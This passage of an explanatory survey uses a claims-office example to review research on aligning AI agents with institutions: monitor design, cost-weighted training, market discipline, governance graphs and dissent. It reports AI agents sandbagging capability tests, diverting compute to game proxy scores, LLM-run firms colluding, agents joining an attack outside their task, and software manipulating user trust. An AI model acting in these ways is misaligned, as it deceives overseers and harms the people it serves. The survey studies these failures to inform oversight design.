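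The charge works best if the bias stays the same or grows. But if a later version of the agent is no longer biased, the old charge makes it underpay every claimant by $250. The cap removes less of the original error but does less damage when it is out of date. An institution may therefore prefer a cap if it expects its agents to change and can't measure their bias often.

Uncertainty about the bias causes similar errors. If the office knows only that the bias is equally likely to be zero or $500, a charge set for the average leaves an error of $250 either way.

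Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can make a biased agent do exactly what people want, even if the monitor that chooses the agent's rewards has an unknown bias too. The designer restricts the monitor to a set of reward schedules in which the one the monitor prefers produces this behavior. The monitor must still be able to observe the agent's bias, for example by reading the agent's reasoning.

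The value of testing an agent before setting its limits depends on how bias changes with ability. Suppose a weak agent can make payments of up to $1,800 and has a bias of $100, while a strong agent can make any payment and has a bias of $400. If the office knew which was which, it would let the weak agent use its full range and cap the strong one at $1,600. But if the office relied on a test, the strong agent could fail on purpose to get the higher limit, which is called sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if bias always rises with ability, testing is no better than giving every agent the same cap. If bias falls with ability, an agent gains nothing by failing, and the office does as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias.

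All of these results are proofs about a deliberately simple model. They also take the agent's preferences as given, although training can change them.

### Training a machine on the institution's costs

An institution could try to avoid a difference in goals by training a program from the start with penalties that match how bad the institution considers each error. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this common practice in *Misaligned by Design* and found that it can backfire. For example, a hospital that considers a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm might train diagnostic software with a penalty 99 times as large for missing pneumonia.

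They trained programs to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and objects in CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs. In most comparisons, they made one category, such as pneumonia or cats, 99 times as important as any other. One group of programs trained with these weights. The other trained without them, and the researchers then adjusted the resulting probabilities to reflect the same costs. If an X-ray has a probability q of showing pneumonia and there are only two possible diagnoses, the adjustment is

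weighted score = 99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q)

A probability of 10% becomes a score of 92%, and a probability of 50% becomes 99%. The hospital acts on any score above 50%, which means any probability above 1%.

Autor and colleagues explain the problem by separating a program's two tasks, which are learning how likely each diagnosis is and then choosing a prediction. The weights give the right choice when the probability is known, but they can weaken the program's incentive to learn it. This incentive is the amount by which a better estimate reduces the program's loss, the measure of error that training is designed to minimise.

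Suppose a program gives every X-ray in a group a 50% chance of pneumonia, then learns to recognise a feature that divides the group into halves with chances of 10% and 90%. Learning this feature reduces the usual loss by 53% but the weighted loss by only 31%, because with the weights the program gives high scores to the whole group beforehand and to both halves afterwards. Training with the weights therefore pushes the program less strongly towards learning the feature.

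The researchers ran each method five times in each of seven comparisons. Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss in all seven, even though the researchers measured the loss with the weights that the other programs had trained on. For pneumonia, the loss fell by 7% and the value of the final classifications, judged by the same costs, rose by 6%. The benefit to the final classifications was often smaller. Their average value did not change for two other chest conditions, and for cats it rose only from 0.988 to 0.989, although the loss fell by 27%.

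The results show that training on the institution's costs can produce a worse program, but the weaker incentive to learn may not be the only reason. In the two-diagnosis version of the theory, weighting weakens the incentive at middling probabilities but strengthens it at extreme ones. Pneumonia appeared in only 0.3% of the training images, so most of the probabilities should have been extremely low. The researchers also reported each program's best performance on the test images during training, which a hospital could not know in advance, but they did so for both methods, so this doesn't obviously favour either.

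The evidence consists of a mathematical argument and experiments on recorded images, with no doctors or new patients. Adjusting decisions after training also helps when an institution's priorities change. A hospital that decides a missed case is only nine times as bad as a false alarm can raise its threshold from 1% to 10% without retraining the program, provided the program's probabilities are reasonably accurate. The method is better suited to a program that classifies cases than to an agent that takes a long series of actions, because the agent's work may not contain a single probability to adjust.

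### Criteria that people can revise

*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) applies a similar separation to longer tasks. A manager model asks a stakeholder a few questions to find out what they want, then writes a list of weighted criteria for the worker agents that do the task. A fixed rule or another model scores how well the work meets each criterion from 0 to 1, and the total score is the weighted average. The workers can use the criteria as instructions, or the system can use the scores to choose among several attempts.

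The claims office could use such criteria for its decision letters:

| Criterion | Original weight | Revised weight | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision is correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The letter explains the reasons | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The letter is short | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

With the original weights, the second draft wins by 0.85 to 0.81. If claimants complain that they don't understand the decisions, the office can revise the weights, and the first draft then wins by 0.88 to 0.80. The office doesn't have to retrain anything, and its staff can read exactly what changed, which they couldn't do by looking at a large set of model parameters.

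A weighted average lets good style make up for a serious mistake. A short letter that clearly explained the wrong decision would still score 0.5 under either set of weights. The office might therefore make correctness a requirement for every letter. The criteria are also a proxy for what the office wants, so anything it forgets to mention does not affect the score.

Masters and colleagues trained the manager to produce criteria that rank outputs as the stakeholder would. The training penalised long lists of criteria and too many questions, since both take time and money. They used 219 sets of criteria based on GDPVal, a benchmark of professional tasks. They report that the manager's criteria preserved the stakeholders' rankings and improved the workers' output.

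This evidence comes from a simulation in which a language model supplied the stakeholder's answers in the training conversations. A real manager may be less consistent or may not know what she wants until she sees a draft. The consultation also takes place before the work begins. The system can apply new preferences once somebody states them, but it cannot notice on its own that the stakeholder's goals have changed.

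### Whether markets discipline AI agents

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses a model of a whole economy to examine whether competition can keep a company's AI agents productive without special rules. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

Each firm in the model gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns a proxy score, such as passing software tests without producing working software. The agent values both the firm's profit and the proxy score, but the owner cares only about profit and cannot directly control how the agent uses the capacity. Whenever the agent diverts some capacity, its best choice satisfies

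m × (profit from one more unit of useful capacity) = ψ ÷ (b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit the agent gives up by diverting one more unit of capacity, where m is the share of profit the firm expects to keep. The right side is the proxy score the agent gains, where ψ is how much the agent values the proxy, b is the capacity already diverted, and b₀ controls how quickly the gains shrink. If the left side is larger even when b is 0, the agent diverts nothing, even though its goal is misaligned.

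Wage changes partly limit how much capacity agents divert from useful work. If agents across the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with and want to hire fewer people. Wages then fall until everyone has a job again. Because useful AI is scarcer and the labour it needs is cheaper, another unit of it adds more to profit. This encourages the agents to return some capacity to useful work.

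Shared risk weakens the discipline in the model. The agents' combined diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output. The disaster reduces the firms' profits but not the agents' proxy scores, so as diversion rises, useful work becomes less attractive relative to the proxy. This effect would disappear if the disaster reduced both rewards by the same proportion.

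The two effects can produce two stable equilibria in the same economy. In Pinter's main example, a disaster destroys 99% of output. The table gives approximate values for each equilibrium.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Share of profit the firm expects to keep (m) | 86% | 2% |
| Profit from one more useful unit, before any disaster | 0.21 | 1.05 |
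| The same profit multiplied by m | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Proxy score from one more diverted unit | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Useful capacity is about five times as profitable at the margin in the high-diversion equilibrium, so wages and scarcity still have an effect. But the share of profit that firms expect to keep is nearly 40 times smaller. If agents expect little diversion elsewhere, they have good reason to work for profit because it is fairly safe. If they expect a lot, they pursue the proxy because profit will probably be lost, and their pursuit of it produces the diversion they expected. A third equilibrium, at 35%, is unstable because small errors in the agents' expectations would grow.

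A gradual change in the agents' goals could therefore have a sudden effect. The weight on the proxy in this example is 0.023, and if it rose above about 0.027, the low-diversion equilibrium would disappear. Lowering the weight back to 0.023 might not return the economy to low diversion, because the high-diversion equilibrium exists at any weight above about 0.017. Pinter doesn't model how an economy moves between equilibria, but if an economy tends to stay near a stable one, preventing this drift would be much easier than reversing it.

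Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the proxy score harder to earn. Pinter finds that more verification does not always make people better off. When one firm verifies more, its agent does more useful work at the current wage, but when all firms do, they compete for the same workers and wages rise, which makes useful AI less profitable and reverses some of the improvement. Without a shared risk of disaster, firms would spend slightly too much on verification. If there is such a risk, verification also reduces it, which may or may not change this conclusion.

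The result is clearer if firms fund verification by buying less AI capacity. If firms together shift a little spending from capacity to verification, starting from the amounts they would choose for themselves, people are better off. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and the risk of disaster fall. Pinter proves this for single-industry economies, near an equilibrium where the feedback from shared risk is not too strong.

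Pinter supports the model with proofs and numerical examples, but he had no data on how much capacity real AI agents divert. To find plausible values, he asked four AI models to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms, three times each. Their central answers implied only one equilibrium, with 1–7% of capacity diverted and a 0.1–1.3% chance of disaster in a year. But the low diversion was mostly an assumption, because the AI models had themselves estimated diversion at 1–6.5% in an economy without shared risk. Two of their more pessimistic scenarios implied chances of disaster of about 68% and 83%. Agreement among the AI models would not be independent evidence either, since they may have learned from many of the same texts.

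## Keeping goals aligned through norms, institutions and mutual adjustment

Reward-based mechanisms cover only what somebody thought to write down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that this limit is unavoidable, and that people cope with it in contracts by relying on outside norms and institutions.

### How people fill the gaps in a contract

A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation. But the parties can't foresee every situation, and a court can't enforce a term that depends on something it can't verify. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate or let a court decide then.

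An AI system's reward has gaps for much the same reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot rewarded for moving boxes across an empty room. If a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't cover vases. A person paid by the box would walk round the vase. Her contract doesn't mention it either, but she has an unwritten obligation not to damage it, which lawyers call an implied term. She expects that she could lose money, her job or her self-respect if she broke it.

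Under Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal, the robot would have to predict what the community would condemn in each case, as a person does, and count that condemnation against the action. They don't propose giving it a list of norms, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, people may not care about the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred.

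Suppose the claims office has a rule to refuse any claim whose documents are more than 30 days late. One claimant misses the deadline because he is unconscious in hospital. The employee gives him more time because she knows her colleagues and any appeal tribunal would think a refusal outrageous. A program given only the written rule would refuse the claim.

Current language models would probably recognise that the patient deserves more time, because they learn from human writing, which is full of norms. But knowing a norm doesn't guarantee acting on it. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and still took part. The penalty for going outside their task wasn't large enough to stop them.

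### Adding consequences to the rules

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose imposing that cost from outside. They argue that AI systems may have no reliable equivalent of guilt or concern for reputation, so their proposal relies entirely on formal penalties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead want to build something like an internal penalty into the system.

The main tool in *Institutional AI* is the governance graph, a public chart of the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. Each state determines what the agent may do. Arrows between the states show the permitted moves, and each arrow has a trigger, such as a second offence. One program checks public records for violations, and another applies the penalties but can make only the moves on the chart.

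The claims office could use such a graph to stop its software from wearing claimants down. Each month, inspectors would sample claims the software handled and measure the share in which it asked for documents more than twice. A month would count as bad if that share exceeded 5%.

| State | What the software may do | What makes the state stricter | How the software returns to active |
|---|---|---|---|
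| Active | Pay or refuse small claims alone | One bad month | – |
| Warned | The same, but inspectors double the sample | Another bad month | One good month |
| Restricted | Pay claims alone; staff approve refusals and requests for documents | Another bad month | Two good months |
| Suspended | Sort claims only | – | The head of the office approves it after an investigation |

If the office also deducted points from the software's score, a purely self-interested program would obey the rule when

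chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule

Suppose wearing claimants down raises the score by 20 points a month, and inspectors detect it one month in four. The penalty then has to be at least 80 points to offset the gain. If a flood doubles the gain, the office must double either the penalty or the chance of detection.

Losing points deters a program only if it tries to keep them. The restrictions in the table limit harm whatever the program's goals are. For example, a program that needs approval for every refusal can harm fewer claimants.

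A fixed trigger can still cause trouble when conditions change. Suppose 2% of claims need a third request in an ordinary month, but 8% do after a flood. Software that made only necessary requests would then face restrictions when the office needed it most. Software could also avoid the trigger while still asking for too much, by putting everything into two very large requests.

Pierucci and colleagues also claim that a governance graph makes large groups of agents easier to check. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might behave badly together, and 100 agents form 4,950. They argue that the graph needs checking only once, however many agents it governs. This is too optimistic, because the graph works only if the penalties outweigh the gains from breaking the rules, and those gains can grow as agents join, become more capable or find new ways to collude.

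### Enforced rules compared with a written ban

In a companion paper, *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of each of two goods to produce. They could collude by dividing the market, so that each made mostly one good and faced little competition for it.

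The researchers compared firms that had no rules against collusion, firms with a written ban in their instructions, and firms under a governance graph with warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit. They ran each condition 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing the division of the market with what competing firms would produce.

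| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph reduced the average score for all six pairings, while the effect of the written ban varied. The ban cut the score for a pair of Grok-4 Fast firms from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for a pair of GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.93 to 3.60.

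This is good evidence that enforcement changed the firms' behaviour, but it probably overstates how much competition improved. The researchers scored collusion on the same market measures that the detection program monitored, so a firm could learn to avoid detection without competing more. Profits would be a more independent check, but the fines may account for part of their 16% fall compared with no rules.

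The experiment also can't show which part of the graph worked. Firms under the graph faced fines and also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, whereas the written ban never changed. A fourth group that received the notices without the fines would help separate their effects.

The threat of punishment did not prevent most violations either. The graph's programs issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Enforcement on that scale would be expensive for a real market regulator, which might also fine some innocent firms.

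Written instructions can work better than they did in this study. In the study of price-setting agents described earlier, one added sentence against collusion removed the agents' extra profit. The two studies used different markets and instructions, so an employer should test a written rule with its own agents before paying for enforcement.

### Ostrom's principles

A governance graph can enforce a bad rule as efficiently as a good one, so it matters who writes the rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, and identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) adapts these principles to organisations that use AI. The claims office could apply them as follows.

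| Ostrom's principle | A version for the claims office |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A published list shows which decisions the software may make alone |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Claimants in a flooded district get longer deadlines |
| A say for those affected | Staff and claimants' representatives help to set the limit on document requests |
| Accountable monitoring | Inspectors report to staff and claimants as well as to managers |
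| Graduated sanctions | The first offence brings a warning and repeated offences bring suspension |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A claimant can have a person review a refusal within a week |
| Outside respect for self-government | The regulator accepts the office's own rules if they comply with the law |
| Several levels of governance | The office, the insurer and the regulator each handle the problems they can best solve |

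Harré illustrates graduated sanctions with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each new offence carries a larger penalty. The same method works for the two insurers' negotiating programs described earlier, each of which always gained 1 point by withholding evidence. Suppose the penalty for withholding is 0.4 points multiplied by the number of offences on record. Once a program has three offences on record, the penalty is 1.2 points, so it does better to share. A program that plans ahead may start sharing sooner, because each offence also raises the penalty for later ones.

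This calculation assumes that somebody detects every offence, which is unlikely when the offence is hiding evidence. If only half of offences are detected, the expected penalty doesn't exceed 1 point until a program has six offences on record, which would typically require withholding evidence about 12 times.

Ostrom's principles rest on evidence from human communities. Harré cites the lobster fishery in Maine, where local groups defend their fishing grounds by first giving intruders verbal warnings, then interfering with their traps, and eventually destroying their equipment or excluding them. These groups are small, and their members know each other and depend on the same lobsters, whereas an insurer's software has no such stake in the office's future. Harré offers only short case sketches of organisations that use automated systems, so it remains unknown whether the principles work as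 well in those organisations.

The lobster fishery also shows that rules can benefit the people who make them at the expense of outsiders. The staff of the claims office might agree on a rule that reduced their own work but made claimants wait longer. Harré's version therefore gives a say to everyone affected by an AI system's decisions, which would include the claimants.

### Machines that respond to people's trust

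Governance graphs change the rules around the parties without changing their goals, while other proposals expect the parties themselves to change. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes machines that estimate a person's trust, expectations and comfort, and consider how their own actions will affect these.

The machine aims to do the task well and keep the person satisfied. It can't observe satisfaction directly, so it infers it from cues such as speech, posture and facial expression. Its actions change the person's state of mind and therefore the cues, which affect what it does next. For example, a robot that detects a loss of trust might slow down and explain its movements to rebuild that trust, even though the task takes longer.

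The loop can also make trust grow when it shouldn't. Suppose the claims software is wrong about 10% of claims, and the employee judges it by how many errors she finds each day. She checks 20 claims a day and finds two errors. This seems acceptable, so the next month she checks only ten a day and finds one. The software now seems to make half as many errors, so she checks even less. If its designer rewards it for her satisfaction, the reward doesn't encourage it to correct her. She would notice the mistake if she looked at the error rate among the claims she checks, which stays at 10%.

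Tsoi and colleagues call the underlying problem "influential inseparability". A machine that can influence a person's state of mind for good can use the same ability to manipulate them. Tsoi and colleagues argue that designers should model this influence openly to be able to limit it, but leave the limits to future work.

Their only data come from a preliminary study with a Boston Dynamics robot. Students steered the robot competently or incompetently, as instructed, and observers who didn't know the instructions rated their competence. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. This shows that people can recognise bad driving, but not that a robot can change what people value or repair trust by adjusting its own behaviour.

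### Adjusting norms and values to each other

*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) applies mutual adjustment to whole organisations. An organisation is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms fit its members' values. If they don't fit, the organisation can revise its norms, its members can reconsider their values, or both. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment.

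The result depends on how much each side gives way. Suppose an office's norm is two hours of careful checking a day, but its staff believe four hours is right. Each quarter, the office moves its norm toward the staff's view by 30% of the remaining gap, and the staff move their view toward the norm by 10% of it. They eventually meet at 3.5 hours. If the staff move by 30% and the office by 10%, they meet at 2.5 hours. The gap closes in both cases, so measuring the gap alone can't show which side gave way more or whether claimants are better off.

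The speed of adjustment also matters. If both sides give way completely at the same time, the norm becomes four hours and the staff now believe in two, so they have swapped positions and still disagree. Ajmeri and colleagues warn that very fast changes can make coordination fail, while very slow ones can leave norms out of date. They also expect tipping points, such as a sudden loss of confidence that leads many people to ignore a norm at once, but nobody has yet established where those points lie.

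### Governing changes in preferences

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and treats changes in people's preferences as something for designers to govern. It adds to the evidence that people construct their preferences, partly through their choices, their tools and the questions researchers ask. An AI system that learns from people's choices therefore learns partly from its own earlier influence, like the claims software that learned from the employee's ratings while her preferences changed.

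Kanwal and Tran adopt the methods of control theory, which engineers use to keep changing systems within limits. A heating system, for example, measures and adjusts the temperature of a room to keep it near a target. Applying these methods to preferences is difficult because somebody has to choose the target. Kanwal and Tran want preferences to change in ways that are coherent, based on accurate beliefs and endorsed by people on reflection, but they don't propose a fixed set of correct preferences. They also want to protect people from manipulation and leave them able to act when the future is uncertain.

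Endorsement on reflection is a weak safeguard by itself. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob became a conspiracy theorist after seeing a conspiracy theory, and might well have endorsed the change afterwards. The requirement for accurate beliefs would rule that case out, but it wouldn't help with an employee who knows all the facts and has come to care less about claimants.

### Aligning institutions together with AI

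An institution that fixes only its software or only its incentives may gain little. Suppose the claims office retrains its software to prioritize careful decisions but keeps the bonus for closed cases. The employee will still rush through the difficult claims the software sends her. If the office drops the bonus but keeps the old software, she may take more care, but the software will still sort the claims badly. Software that perfectly follows an institution's goals will also carry out its worst policies, which is a reason to examine those policies before improving the software.

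Some supporters of this broader approach also argue that utility functions leave out too much to represent values. A utility function can record that the employee gives the hospital patient more time, but not why. Without her reasons, nobody can tell whether she would do the same for a claimant in prison. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, a person's sense of identity and abstract values, any of which may conflict with the others. A single ranking hides these conflicts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue for basing alignment on the standards of a social role.

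Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that norms belong to groups and can't be reduced to individual preferences. For example, everyone in an office might privately prefer to leave early on Fridays but stay because they expect the others to disapprove. A program that learned only their private preferences would wrongly predict that everyone leaves early.

An economist could reply that a utility function can include identity, temptation or other people's disapproval, and that economists have built such models, several of which Kanwal and Tran cite. The thinness would then be a fault of particular models rather than of utility functions in general. Adding factors also makes a model harder to test. The multitask model made a clear prediction about quality that researchers could check in Chinese factories, whereas a model with four changing layers of preference could explain almost any result after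 the fact.

Richer values are also harder to enforce. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties to a contract often leave out terms that would be expensive to verify. An instruction to treat claimants with compassion can't be enforced with a fine until somebody decides how to measure compassion, and that measure is another proxy.

The reply is stronger on enforcement than on the choice of what to enforce, because the office needs to know people's reasons to judge whether a rule makes sense in a new case. Staff can debate those reasons when they write a rule and still use a simple measure to check whether people and software follow it. The field experiments on mission suggest that norms can also guide work that nobody measures.

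### When influence becomes manipulation

Any system that adjusts to people may also steer them towards the preferences that are easiest to satisfy. As one safeguard, Tsoi and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly a machine may change a person's trust in it. But if trust is scored from 0 to 100 and may change by at most 2 points a month, the machine could still raise it by 48 points in two years. The limit could also do harm if the machine developed a serious fault, because an honest warning should reduce trust immediately. A better limit would depend on how well the person's trust matches the machine's actual error rate.

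Deliberate influence is not always manipulation. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools teach fairness and health services discourage smoking. An insurer may also legitimately teach new employees to care about claimants. A useful test is whether the influence would still work if people knew about it and could refuse it. A training course that explains why claimants need prompt answers would probably pass this test, while software that hid its errors to seem reliable would fail it.

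### Legitimate dissent

An institution can also misuse the idea of alignment by treating every objection as a fault in the person who objects. Misalignment alone doesn't show which party should change. An employee who refuses to wear claimants down is misaligned with managers who want her to, but the managers are in the wrong.

Harré illustrates the danger with a scheduling algorithm at Amazon. He writes that it gave workers back-to-back shifts less than eight hours apart while technically complying with company policy, and that the workers had no say in its design. Absences and safety incidents increased, workers protested, and the company eventually abandoned the system. A manager who looked only at attendance might have concluded that the workers lacked commitment, although their absences were evidence of a problem with the schedule. Harré's account doesn't show whether giving workers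 a say would have prevented the problem.

The proposals differ in who decides what counts as aligned and who can object.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who may contest the decision, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Implied terms | The wider community, and courts in a dispute | Either party to the contract, in court |
| Governance graph | Whoever designs the graph | Auditors, who can inspect the rules and the record of penalties |
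| Ostrom's principles | The people affected, within the law | Anyone affected, through a quick dispute process |
| Coadaptive alignment | The designer, who chooses what the machine rewards | The user, mainly through reactions that the machine interprets |
| Value-norm equilibrium | The organisation for norms, and each member for their own values | Members, by debating a norm or openly breaking it and giving reasons |
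| Constructive alignment | The people whose preferences change, subject to the other conditions | The same people, by rejecting the change on reflection |

Coadaptive alignment gives people the least say, because a machine may misclassify an objection as a bad mood and try to soothe the person. Ostrom's principles let people change the rules, which gives them the most say. Governance graphs make penalties visible, but an audit confirming that the software applied a rule correctly doesn't show that the rule is fair.

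Among researchers who propose mutual adjustment, Ajmeri and colleagues take dissent most seriously. They argue that disobedience may be desirable in a system that works well, and that people could test norms by committing low-risk violations and justifying them openly. They treat a single violation as possible noise and a pattern of violations as a sign that a norm needs attention.

The claims office could do this by letting employees refuse an instruction if they give a written reason, and having an independent reviewer examine each refusal. If 30 employees object to the limit on deadline extensions and the reviewer agrees with 24 of them, the office should probably change the limit. If one employee objects to 30 different instructions and the reviewer agrees with her on only two, the problem is more likely to lie with her.

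Managers can easily dismiss objections that threaten their own targets, as Wells Fargo's leaders did, so the reviewer should be independent, with pay that does not depend on the rule under review. Claimants should be able to use the same process, since staff may have no reason to object to a rule that harms only claimants.

AI agents need a narrower right to object. An agent that refuses to send an abusive letter protects the claimant, but one that acts on its own idea of justice could pay claims the law doesn't allow. The office could let an agent refuse an instruction and pass the case to a person, but not choose a different action itself. Another AI agent should not take that person's place, because agents often defer to each other when they review each other's work.
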